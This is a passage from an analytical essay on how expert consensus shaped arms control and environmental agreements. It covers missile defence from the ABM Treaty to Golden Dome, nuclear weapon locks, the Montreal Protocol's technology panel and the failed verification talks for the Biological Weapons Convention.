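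In 1968, the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could exploit this. Besides adding decoys, it could build more warheads, destroy the defender's radars or blind them with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. Most of these measures cost less than the defensive improvements needed to overcome them, and an attacker could choose among them after seeing the defence.

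A nuclear defence also has to work nearly every time. Suppose ten warheads are incoming and the defence has an independent 90% chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To have a 95% chance of doing so, the defence would need a success rate of about 99.5% against each warhead.

A treaty banning missile shields can save both sides money even if every expert doubts that a shield would protect anyone. A government that sees its rival building a shield can't be sure how well it will work, so it adds missiles to be safe. The rival then faces more missiles and wants a larger shield. A ban was also fairly easy to verify, because a nationwide defence needed very large radars that took years to build and were visible to satellites.

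American officials made this argument to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at a summit in 1967. He replied that defensive weapons save lives and offensive ones take them. American and Soviet scientists also debated the matter at the Pugwash conferences, which were unofficial meetings on nuclear dangers. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, writes that the Soviet side had come to accept American arguments about deterrence.

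The political scientist Emanuel Adler gave much of the credit for the treaty to an American epistemic community of strategists and scientists, writing in the same 1992 journal issue in which Haas defined that term. The change in the Soviet position fits this account, but both governments also had practical reasons to sign. Soviet leaders had reason to fear an expensive competition in radars and computers, where the United States was ahead. The American programme had weak political support and survived a 1969 Senate vote only because the Vice President broke a tie. The treaty also let the Soviet Union keep the system it was building around Moscow. Expert agreement probably helped most by giving the two governments a shared reason to regard limits on defence as part of limiting missiles, a view Kosygin had not held in 1967.

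### Reagan's shield and the physicists

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme that he hoped would make nuclear missiles useless. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed "Star Wars", explored space-based lasers and particle beams that might destroy missiles soon after launch, before they could release decoys. Critics replied that missiles with faster-burning engines would leave these weapons little time to fire, and that the satellites would be easy targets. In 1985 Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, set a standard that many critics accepted. A defence would have to survive being attacked, and adding to it would have to cost less than the extra missiles needed to overcome it.

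The American Physical Society, the main organisation of American physicists, published a study of beam weapons in April 1987 by a panel with access to classified research. The panel concluded that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. Its members also thought it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to decide whether such weapons could be effective. They did not say that a defence was impossible, and they did not assess rocket interceptors. Managers of the missile defence programme were already turning to interceptors, which were closer to existing technology, so the programme's supporters could continue despite the study's findings.

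Soviet scientists had reached similar conclusions earlier. According to Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, soon after Reagan's speech the Soviet commission that oversaw military industry set up a review led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov. The reviewers judged that neither side was likely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000. Velikhov also led a group of scientists who worked closely with American colleagues and published their own sceptical reports.

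The sceptics did not stop the Soviet government from starting its own programmes. On 15 July 1985 it approved two large sets of projects, one for ground-based missile defence and one for weapons in space. Both were meant to give the country the technology for a layered defence by 1995, in case it decided to deploy one. Podvig found that the defence industry saw Reagan's programme as a chance to get money for existing projects, many from the 1970s. The sceptical reports may even have helped these projects, because they recommended further research on beam weapons.

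Westwick shows that some Soviet officials worried about "space-strike weapons", meaning satellites that could hit targets on the ground almost without warning. Soviet scientists who doubted that SDI could stop missiles had described this danger in a 1984 report. Two American analysts, including Albert Latter, who devised the cavity theory in the test ban dispute, calculated in 1985 that lasers strong enough for missile defence could burn cities. A weapon that failed to stop missiles could therefore still frighten the other side.

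American experts considered and dismissed this fear. The Secretary of State, George Shultz, had suggested negotiating limits on space-strike weapons while keeping SDI. In March 1986 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences told his department that attacks on the ground from space were technically feasible but much less useful than nuclear missiles, and that it saw no reason to pursue Shultz's distinction. The committee's technical judgement was probably sound, but the committee assumed that Soviet leaders would judge the weapons by how useful they were to Americans. Its advice ruled out a possible compromise, though it is hard to know whether the Soviet government would have accepted one that left the rest of SDI in place.

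### Reykjavik

Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met at Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev offered deep cuts in long-range missiles and the removal of intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and by the end the two men were discussing the abolition of all nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev made his offers as a single package, on the condition that both countries stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and confine work on space-based defences to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement. According to the American account in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, the package focused on "killing" SDI and would have made the ABM Treaty stricter than its own terms.

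If Velikhov's commission was right, neither side could have deployed beam weapons during the ten years that Gorbachev wanted the limits to last. The American Physical Society's panel later largely agreed. A limit on tests in space would have hampered rocket interceptors more, and Reagan feared that Congress would stop paying for a programme that could not leave the laboratory. Still, experts on both sides could have told their leaders that the disputed tests had little immediate military value, and some had, but the leaders cared more about what the tests symbolised.

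### Why Gorbachev untied the package

On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would negotiate a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles, without requiring limits on SDI. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington that December. When Reagan told him there that the United States intended to deploy its missile defence, Gorbachev answered that he thought it was a waste of money and would not work.

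A popular explanation credits Sakharov. Gorbachev had released him from seven years of internal exile in December 1986, and in mid-February Sakharov told a disarmament forum in Moscow that the government should stop tying missile cuts to SDI. The announcement came two weeks later. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued more broadly in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Velikhov and other scientists with contacts abroad had spent years preparing the ground for the change.

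The order of events casts some doubt on the story about Sakharov. Gorbachev had asked his advisers in March 1986, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" He therefore knew the sceptical case seven months before he let the Reykjavik talks fail over the programme. According to the National Security Archive, notes from a Politburo meeting on 30 October 1986 show that he had largely accepted Reagan's wording on SDI research by then, more than three months before Sakharov spoke. The American Physical Society's study appeared too late to have influenced the February decision.

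Political advice pointed the same way. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) includes a Soviet record of a meeting that February between Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, and prominent Americans, among them Henry Kissinger. The visitors told him that further progress was impossible while the Soviet side insisted on its package. According to Politburo notes translated by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev argued later that month that untying the package would make the biggest impression on world opinion. He also complained that Reagan was playing for time to develop SDI, which suggests that scientists had not convinced him the programme was harmless.

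Gorbachev had military reasons to want this treaty in any case, because it would remove American missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory at very short notice. He was also making concessions that had nothing to do with missile defence. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, cite his decision to give up the Oka, one of the Soviet army's most advanced missiles.

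Podvig makes a better case for expert influence, and it does not depend on Sakharov. Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry for ways to defeat an American missile defence. They proposed engines that burn out sooner, missiles that rotate so that a laser cannot heat them as easily, better decoys and weapons to attack the satellites. Most of these measures used proven technology and were fairly cheap. Podvig argues that the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue arms reductions. The government never carried out the plans for its missiles, partly because it meant them as insurance in case the talks failed.

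The leadership did not approve these plans until July 1987, so the plans cannot fully explain a decision made in February. But they had taken shape by the end of 1986 and could have reassured Gorbachev before he signed in December 1987. Podvig found that progress in the talks, in turn, weakened support for the Soviet space weapons. In February 1987 officials removed most of the weapon experiments from Skif-DM, a test spacecraft for an orbiting laser, because they would have embarrassed Soviet diplomats.

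Soviet behaviour in the parallel talks on long-range missiles is another reason for caution. If scientists had persuaded Gorbachev that SDI did not matter, he could have dropped the link there too, but Westwick found that the Soviet Union kept it until 1989. Soviet leaders had more reason to keep it in those talks, because cuts in long-range missiles would leave fewer of them to overwhelm a shield. Scientific advice probably made the 1987 concession seem acceptable, while politics determined when Gorbachev made it and which treaty it covered. A costed plan for beating the shield seems to have been more useful than scepticism about whether the shield would work, which had failed to stop the Soviet programmes of 1985.

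The wider effect of SDI on the Cold War is still disputed. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, believes it played some part in ending the conflict, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig's documents suggest that it mostly hindered arms control, and that Soviet spending on a response was too small to strain the economy.

### Golden Dome

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. *Defending America* (Trachtenberg, 2025) explains that President George W. Bush wanted a limited defence against countries such as North Korea. The United States now has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for this purpose. Russia kept some of the projects that Soviet engineers had started in answer to SDI. In 2004 it tested a gliding warhead from the 1980s and presented it as a response to the new American plans.

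The American Physical Society's 2025 panel examined whether existing or proposed systems could stop one North Korean missile, or ten launched in quick succession. It judged that current American capabilities were low and would probably remain low for the next 15 years. It did not assess defences against Russian and Chinese forces, which would be harder to stop. The panel also noted that a defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but rivals start to react as soon as work on it begins.

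In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, to defend against any adversary, including Russia and China. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated that a system with roughly these capabilities would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The administration's figure was $175 billion, later raised to $185 billion. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, interceptors in orbit account for about 60% of the budget office's total. The office estimated that engaging ten missiles launched almost simultaneously would take 7,800 satellites and cost about $720 billion.

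That is 780 satellites and $72 billion for each missile. The numbers are so large because satellites in low orbits are over the wrong part of the world most of the time and last only about five years. Stopping 20 missiles launched together from the same area would take roughly twice as many satellites as stopping 10, and the 10 extra missiles would cost the enemy far less than $720 billion. The physicists' estimate is even higher for the newest type of missile, which uses solid fuel and finishes its boost phase sooner. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, quotes the 2025 panel's figure of at least 1,600 interceptors to stop one such missile.

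General Michael Guetlein, the programme's director, rejects the comparison, saying that the budget office "is not estimating what I'm building" (Atlantic Council, *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*). Most details are secret, so outsiders cannot check his claim. Some supporters consider it settled that the system is feasible. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2025) said that the question was now whether the United States would choose to build a comprehensive defence, not whether it could.

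Lamb and Grego (2026) disagree in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. They led the 2025 panel, but in this article they go beyond its findings and write that the United States has no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. But they report that Golden Dome's leaders now intend to start with the narrower task of defending against a strike on American leaders or an attack by a country like North Korea. Some of the disagreement is therefore about the goal. Even if physicists agree that a shield against Russia would fail, that does not settle whether a smaller defence is worth its price.

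The physicists' doubts have not reassured the countries the shield is meant to stop. Russia and China warned in a joint statement in May 2025 that the project would be destabilising, according to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026). The 2025 panel described new Russian and Chinese weapons as a hedge against future American breakthroughs. This caution is understandable, because a government that orders a missile today expects to rely on it for decades, and the panel looked only 15 years ahead.

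### Sharing locks with rivals

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps anyone without the code from arming it. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s to weapons it kept in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft. The first were fairly simple combination locks. Later versions are built into the weapon's inner workings and can disable it after several wrong guesses.

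An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too, so it had a reason to share the idea of weapon locks. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the complexity of such devices explains why the United States helped some nuclear rivals with them and refused others. A government can share a simple device by explaining the principle and letting the other side's engineers work out the rest. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that engineers pick up by working together and can't easily write down. Sharing that knowledge requires long conversations between nuclear weapon designers, and each side has to trust the other not to use them for spying.

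Ding compared four decisions by the United States, using government records and interviews to trace how officials reached them.

| Country | Type of device | Contact between weapons engineers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Simple | Almost none | Shared |
| China, 1990s | Complex | Recent and limited | Withheld |
| Pakistan, after its 1998 tests | Complex | Almost none | Withheld |
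| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Close and regular | Shared |

Sharing the idea of weapon locks with the Soviet Union took little more than talking about them. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the new locks at an arms control conference in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. The Cuban missile crisis had taken place only two months earlier, and the two governments trusted each other very little.

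Russian and American weapons designers knew each other well by the time they discussed complex devices. Those who later worked on preventing nuclear explosions had met in 1988, during joint measurements of tests in Nevada and Kazakhstan that were meant to settle an argument about the size of explosions. The two sides' laboratories began regular exchanges after the Soviet Union broke up, and in 1994 the two governments signed an agreement on warhead safety and security that let the specialists share sensitive technical information.

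China had no comparable history with the United States. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos when the Russian exchanges began, describes China in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) as a latecomer to nuclear science and security that was eager to learn from the Americans. Chinese and American laboratories started their own programme in the mid-1990s, but it ended within a few years amid American accusations that China had stolen warhead designs. Pakistani officials worried that American locks might contain a hidden means of disabling their weapons, and the United States gave them other help, such as training and equipment for guarding nuclear sites.

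The contrast between the Soviet Union and Pakistan is the most persuasive part of Ding's comparison. If friendly relations decided whom the United States helped, it would have been more willing to help Pakistan, its partner in the war in Afghanistan after 2001, than the Soviet Union, its main enemy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a competing explanation for Pakistan, because it forbids the United States to help countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers with nuclear weapons. The treaty does not explain why the United States refused to help China, which is one of the five.

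Trust between engineers is harder to separate from good relations between governments in the Russian case. In the 1990s Russia was short of money, unusually open and no longer an enemy, and these conditions may have produced both the contacts and the sharing. The designers first met before the Soviet collapse, which supports Ding, but they needed Gorbachev's and Reagan's approval to do so. The comparison makes Ding's mechanism plausible, but with four cases and a single supplier it does not show how much contact is enough.

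If Ding is right, a consensus that a complex safety device works is not enough to get the device to a rival. Governments would also have to build working relationships years before they need them. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws this lesson for AI, but warns that help with safety could also improve a rival's capabilities. It suggests that starting with risk management procedures or incident reporting may be safer. Some American and Chinese nuclear specialists still maintain contacts of this kind. In July 2026 NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, held a two-day meeting with Chinese experts near Beijing, although official cooperation on nuclear security had stopped.

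Critics of sharing locks argue that making weapons safer encourages riskier deployment, the same risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues found in their model. Pakistan reportedly kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, which made an unauthorised launch difficult even without locks. Good locks might have persuaded its generals that they could store the weapons assembled and ready to fire. The early American locks had a similar effect. Members of Congress who visited bases in Europe in 1960 were alarmed to find nuclear weapons on allied aircraft with very little to stop a pilot from taking off. Installing locks resolved their concern, and the weapons stayed in Europe. The locks made each weapon harder to misuse, but without them Congress might have insisted on withdrawing some of the weapons.

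## Ozone and biological weapons

In 1989 a panel of engineers and other specialists told governments they could eliminate almost all use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and the next year they agreed to do so. In 1993 a group of government experts told the members of the Biological Weapons Convention that some ways of checking compliance would help, but that none could prove on its own whether a country was breaking the ban. Talks on a verification agreement began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001.

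### Knowing the danger and knowing the remedy

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foams, solvents and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, it required developed countries to cut CFC consumption to 20% below 1986 levels by 1994 and 50% below by 1998.

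The scientific case for these cuts still rested on predictions. By the time the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) issued its *Synthesis Report* (1989), researchers had strong evidence that industrial chlorine and bromine were mainly responsible for the ozone hole over Antarctica. They had also measured winter ozone losses of 3% to 5.5% over two decades in much of the northern hemisphere. Even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits, atmospheric chlorine would at least double over the next century.

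These findings showed that halving CFC use was not enough, but they did not show whether anyone could do without CFCs, which earlier experts had doubted. In 1979 the RAND Corporation estimated that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put the limit at 50%. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002), the policy scholar Edward Parson describes both studies and argues that supporters of deeper cuts could not rebut such figures because the companies had most of the technical knowledge. The United States had also just given up CFCs in most spray cans, so the estimates covered only the uses that were harder to replace.

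### Engineers from the affected firms

The Montreal Protocol required governments to review its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals regularly with the help of expert panels. In late 1988 they set up four, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The technology panel's organisers decided that most of the people they needed worked in industry, so they divided the work by use, with separate groups for refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and fire extinguishers. Most members came from companies that used the chemicals. Negotiators distrusted CFC manufacturers after years of obstruction, so the panel left out the manufacturers' experts until 1990.

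Companies lent the panel their best engineers, which they do not usually do for people writing rules against them. Parson's explanation is that the 1987 cuts had already put CFC users under pressure. Firms that had to halve their use of a solvent wanted to know what others were trying, and the panel let competitors solve the problem together while protected from antitrust law. Engineers also learned which products customers would soon need.

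To guard against bias, the organisers chose people who understood the same technology but had different interests in it. Someone selling a substitute might exaggerate its readiness, but an engineer whose company would have to use it had good reason to object. Parson found that this worked less well in two situations. Reports were weak when members thought they could block further controls, and members withheld information when a judgement might greatly benefit or ruin a particular firm.

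A group of 110 experts from 22 countries wrote the first technology report. They counted a reduction as technically feasible if substitutes would not substantially harm the performance and reliability of the affected products. By that test, the world could cut its production and consumption of the five controlled CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. Foam makers could reach that level by 1995, while old car air conditioners would still need some CFCs after 2000.

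The estimate depended partly on a forecast that new chemicals would prove safe and reach the market, although the final test results were at least three years away. The economists expected the first 50% of the cuts to have little or no net cost, but their estimates for the rest varied widely.

### From half to zero

The governments tightened the CFC limits twice in the next few years, each time after a report from the panels.

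| Year of decision | Latest finding of the technology panel | CFC limits for developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1987, Montreal | None, because the panel did not yet exist | 50% cut by 1998 |
| 1990, London | At least a 95% cut is feasible by 2000 | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, 100% by 2000 |
| 1992, Copenhagen | A virtual phase-out is feasible between 1993 and 1997 | 100% cut by the start of 1996 |

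The finding published in UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) cannot have given governments the goal of phasing out CFCs by 2000. The report is dated 25 July, and member governments had already resolved in Helsinki that May to meet that goal, according to *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of the talks. Delegates may have heard early results before then, since the panels had been at work for months.

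The finding probably did more to help turn that goal into a binding timetable. Later in 1989 UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, presented the panels' conclusions to the negotiators and then proposed ending CFC production and cutting consumption by 95% by the end of the century, according to UNEP's *Final Report* on the session. The 95% figure came from the panel.

The panel disagreed about halons, which firefighters used on electrical and fuel fires. Most of its halon experts thought a complete phase-out was possible by 2005, some thought a 60% cut was the most achievable within five years, and others thought any timetable was premature. The governments meeting in London nevertheless agreed to end halon production by 2000, the same date as for CFCs, with possible exemptions for essential uses. Agreement therefore did not strictly require a consensus on feasibility, at least once governments had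 decided to act and had allowed for exemptions.

By 1991 world CFC consumption was already 40% below its 1986 level, and 240 experts from 38 countries judged that developed countries could virtually end their use of the controlled chemicals between 1993 and 1997. They warned that moving the CFC deadline from 2000 to 1997 could cost several billion dollars, because owners would have to replace or convert working equipment, and that an even earlier date would cost disproportionately more (UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991)). Governments meeting in Copenhagen still chose 1996, partly because scientists had found the first significant ozone losses in spring and summer, when people spend more time in the sun.

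### Profit, trade and American pressure

In the talks before Montreal, the United States pressed for much deeper cuts than the European Community wanted, and members of Congress proposed restricting imports from countries that did not act. This pressure helps to explain the 1987 treaty, but by 1989 the Europeans needed little pressure. That November, a British minister told Parliament that Britain would halve its CFC consumption by the end of the year, ten years ahead of the deadline, and was pressing for a worldwide phase-out in 2000 (Hansard, 1989).

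The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, partly to stop producers from moving their factories to those countries. The restrictions gave importers a reason to join, but did not determine how deep the cuts would be. China and India stayed out at first despite the restrictions. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the London meeting had approved a $240 million fund to help developing countries pay for the switch away from CFCs.

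A third explanation is that chemical companies came to expect larger profits from substitutes than from CFCs. According to C2ES (2015), an American climate policy institute, a few multinationals at first controlled the patents on making hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), one of the main groups of substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in March 1988, before the technology panel existed, that it would stop making CFCs.

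The panels' figures show that the profits were far from certain. The panels expected new fluorine-based chemicals to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and to take up to 40% of the old CFC market, with other methods, such as cleaning circuit boards with water, taking the rest. At a 40% share, sales of the new chemicals would bring in between 80% and 200% of the old revenue (0.4 × 2 and 0.4 × 5), and the new chemicals were more expensive to make. Few customers would pay those prices while they could still buy CFCs. Because the profits depended on a ban, commercial interest is a better explanation for why producers stopped resisting than for why governments acted.

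The treaty also made the remedy more feasible. In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2025) compared research on CFC substitutes with research on molecules that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. In an earlier version of the study, patents on substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group after governments signed the protocol, and scientific articles rose by 500%. Alarm about the ozone hole grew at about the same time and may explain some of this increase. Not all of the basic chemistry was new, since C2ES notes that companies had patented some ways of making HFCs in response to the 1974 warning. But if Dugoua is right that the treaty prompted much of the work, a consensus on substitutes might have taken much longer to form if governments had waited for it before agreeing to any cuts.

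### A weapon that needs one room

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no formal verification system. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat for the outbreak. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had done offensive work at the site.

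Checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is hard because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. The convention forbids germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, so whether a country is violating it depends on what the country intends. Physical evidence may also be scarce, according to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004), because a few kilograms of a biological agent could sicken or kill thousands of people, and equipment in a single room could produce enough for an attack. A government would not need a stockpile, because it could take over a legitimate factory and grow the agent from starter cultures within days.

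Chemical weapons are easier to monitor than biological weapons. Their main ingredients also have peaceful uses, but manufacturers make them in a limited number of plants, which need recognisable equipment because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. Countries can declare all of these plants, and inspectors can visit them regularly. By contrast, the American government estimated that the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of facilities relevant to the ban on biological weapons.

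### Twenty-one measures

In 1991, several countries wanted to negotiate an agreement to verify the ban on biological weapons. The United States refused because it believed no international system could do this, and would accept only a technical study. Member states therefore set up a group of governmental experts, known as VEREX, which met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993.

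The experts examined 21 possible measures. Some were off-site, such as declarations, satellite images, and surveys of trade data and scientific publications. Others required entry to a site, including interviews, visual inspections, audits, sampling, medical examinations and continuous monitoring by instruments or staff. The experts judged each measure by six criteria, which included its ability to distinguish forbidden from permitted work, its cost and its effect on commercial secrets. Several assessments of off-site measures from the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) show the difficulty.

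| Measure | Possible use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Provide a baseline for other checks | No country is likely to declare forbidden work |
| Surveys of publications | Help inspectors choose sites | Not all relevant work appears in print |
| Satellite images | Cover large areas | Weapons work has no known distinctive appearance from outside |
| Samples taken outside a site | May help at open-air test sites | High risk of both false alarms and missed violations |

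The group also looked at five combinations of measures. It found that some measures worked better together, for example when declarations helped inspectors decide what to look for, but that combining measures could also make some limitations worse. The Netherlands and Canada had held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain had held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The three governments reported that neither inspection had compromised commercial secrets.

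The experts agreed that no single measure could reliably distinguish forbidden from permitted work. They also agreed that the measures could be "useful to varying degrees" in increasing confidence, and that some would strengthen the convention. Their mandate did not include proposing a system, and their summary contains no estimate of how often any combination of measures would detect a violation. Ward, deputy head of the American delegation in the later talks, called the results "vague and inconclusive".

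A change of government in Washington did more than the report to make negotiations possible. Ward writes that the Clinton administration shared its predecessor's doubts about verification but thought that greater openness could still deter violations. In a November 1993 summary of the report, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the American government announced that it would promote measures to make biological activities more transparent. The two administrations thus drew opposite conclusions from much the same technical judgement, as had happened with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests.

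### Six years of talks

Member states agreed in September 1994 to negotiate a legally binding protocol. To get the consensus they needed, they gave the negotiators several aims that had little to do with the experts' findings. Western countries wanted declarations and inspections. Russia wanted to define the convention's terms, and many developing countries wanted technical aid and easier access to biological equipment.

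Ward describes how these aims clashed. Russia proposed threshold quantities of germs below which a site would count as innocent, although a small culture can grow into a large one within days. It also opposed investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, which might have exposed another accident like the one at Sverdlovsk. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted limits on the export controls that kept equipment from countries suspected of weapons work. The Western countries also disagreed with each other. The European Union wanted a system modelled on the one for chemical weapons, but many American officials thought that model unsuitable.

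In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, who had also chaired VEREX, proposed a compromise text. In May, China, Iran, Pakistan and others called for a return to the old draft, which still contained unresolved alternatives. Yet by July some fifty countries, nearly all of those taking part, had spoken in favour of concluding the talks, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. It adds that some delegates suspected others of supporting the text only because they expected the United States to block it.

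### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 Ambassador Donald Mahley announced that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. He argued in his speech, the State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), that the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify, would do little to deter violators, and would put at risk business secrets and American defences against biological attack.

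Mahley's main technical objection was that routine visits would rarely reach facilities making weapons. Countries would declare only some of their relevant facilities, and inspectors would visit only some of those. If a country had 10,000 relevant facilities, declared 500 and received 50 visits a year (invented numbers), a facility picked at random would have a 0.5% chance of a visit in any year. A government hiding a weapons facility would also leave it undeclared. Mahley added that most visits would go to countries with large biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to be making weapons.

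Mahley said his government had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not give useful, accurate or complete information. This problem differs from the one in Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control, in which inspections would reveal a violation but also expose too many secrets.

His argument was strongest against routine visits. The protocol also provided for investigations of particular suspicions, which do not depend on chance, though Russia, China and others were trying to weaken them. The European Union disagreed that the protocol's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. James Leonard, a former American arms control negotiator, told Congress that same month that the protocol was imperfect but would make the United States safer, according to the State Department's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). Much of the dispute was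 about whether the protocol should prove compliance or increase openness, and both sides could cite VEREX, which had found that no single measure was conclusive but that several would help.

Ward argues that the talks would have failed even without the American decision, because Russia, China and Iran would have blocked any text that Western countries could accept. He had an interest in defending his own government, but the objections he lists are in the negotiators' working papers. Under the consensus rule, one firm refusal was enough to prevent agreement. Nobody can know whether those countries would have kept refusing once the United States had accepted the text.

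### Different experts with a different problem

The ozone panel could pick its own members and write its reports with little political oversight. VEREX consisted of government delegations that had to agree on every conclusion, so any delegation could insist on weakening a plain statement it disliked. This helps explain why its report was vague, but independent biologists might not have been much more encouraging. Inspectors looking for a weapons programme face people who are trying to deceive them and can change their methods, whereas engineers replacing CFCs had to solve a fixed technical problem.

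Companies also had more reason to help with ozone than with biological weapons. Users of CFCs had to meet legal limits and learned how from the panel, while some of their suppliers hoped to profit. Drug companies had no such limits to meet and little to gain from inspections, which might reveal their production methods or expose them to false accusations. The British, Dutch and Canadian trials suggested that inspectors could protect commercial secrets, but two visits arranged by friendly governments were not enough to reassure the whole industry.

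The ozone engineers gave governments a percentage and a date, which Tolba could copy into a proposal. VEREX gave them a list of measures with strengths and weaknesses, and negotiators still had to decide what system would be good enough. The halon decision suggests that governments could agree without a clear answer, and a clear answer about biological weapons might well have been that reliable verification was impossible. Governments had also agreed on the 1987 cuts before they asked the ozone engineers how to go further, whereas in 1991 the United States accepted the biological study as a substitute for negotiations.

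### The working group since 2022

The members of the Biological Weapons Convention did not formally return to verification for two decades. In December 2022 they set up a working group on strengthening the convention, and its seven topics included compliance and verification. Ward, by then the American special representative, led the US delegation that agreed to the group. Its chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, circulated a first draft of its recommendations in 2025, and a session in February 2026 made only modest progress.

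The ninth session, from 17 to 21 August 2026, went better. By its end, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The agreed text included almost all the points on verification, but those points only describe what future discussions might cover. Delegates also settled several details of a proposed body to review scientific developments, which would give the convention a standing source of expert advice, as the Montreal Protocol has had since its early years. A second proposed body would promote technical cooperation with developing countries, which many of those countries had also wanted in the 1990s.

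The group has one more session, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before its mandate expires. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" if the members do not agree. Individual delegates, though not whole delegations, have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and could cover investigations of alleged attacks. Governments could then avoid the argument over technical cooperation, but the Protocol does not ban making or storing the weapons. The convention does, and VEREX found that ban hard to check.

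## Comparisons across many treaties

The outcome of each negotiation described so far has several plausible explanations, and a single case rarely shows which is right. Some political scientists have therefore compared expert groups across negotiations to learn when experts have influence. Others have scored sets of environmental agreements and looked for statistical patterns.

### When governments turn to experts

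The best-known theory, proposed by Haas in 1992, has three steps: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. Governments become uncertain when their success depends on what other states choose, or when they can only partly estimate the consequences of acting. They then want someone to explain how a physical or social process works, which for Haas did not include guessing another state's intentions. On his account, for example, a seismologist can tell a government what its instruments would record but not whether its rival plans to cheat.

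Interpretation comes from an epistemic community, whose members share values, beliefs about causes, tests of validity and a policy aim. They may tell leaders directly where their country's interests lie, or describe the problem so that leaders can work this out themselves. Finally, members take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, where their views can outlast the crisis that brought them in. Governments were creating many such posts. Haas cites figures showing that the number of ministries worldwide rose from about 850 around 1950 to 2,500 by 1975, partly because the number of independent countries doubled.

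Haas expected experts to have the most influence when leaders have no settled view, such as when they are regulating something for the first time. The experts also have to agree, since politics tends to decide the matter when they split into factions. They need positions from which they can affect policy, and a network that crosses borders should have a more lasting effect than a national one. Even then, the distribution of power between states limits what experts can achieve.

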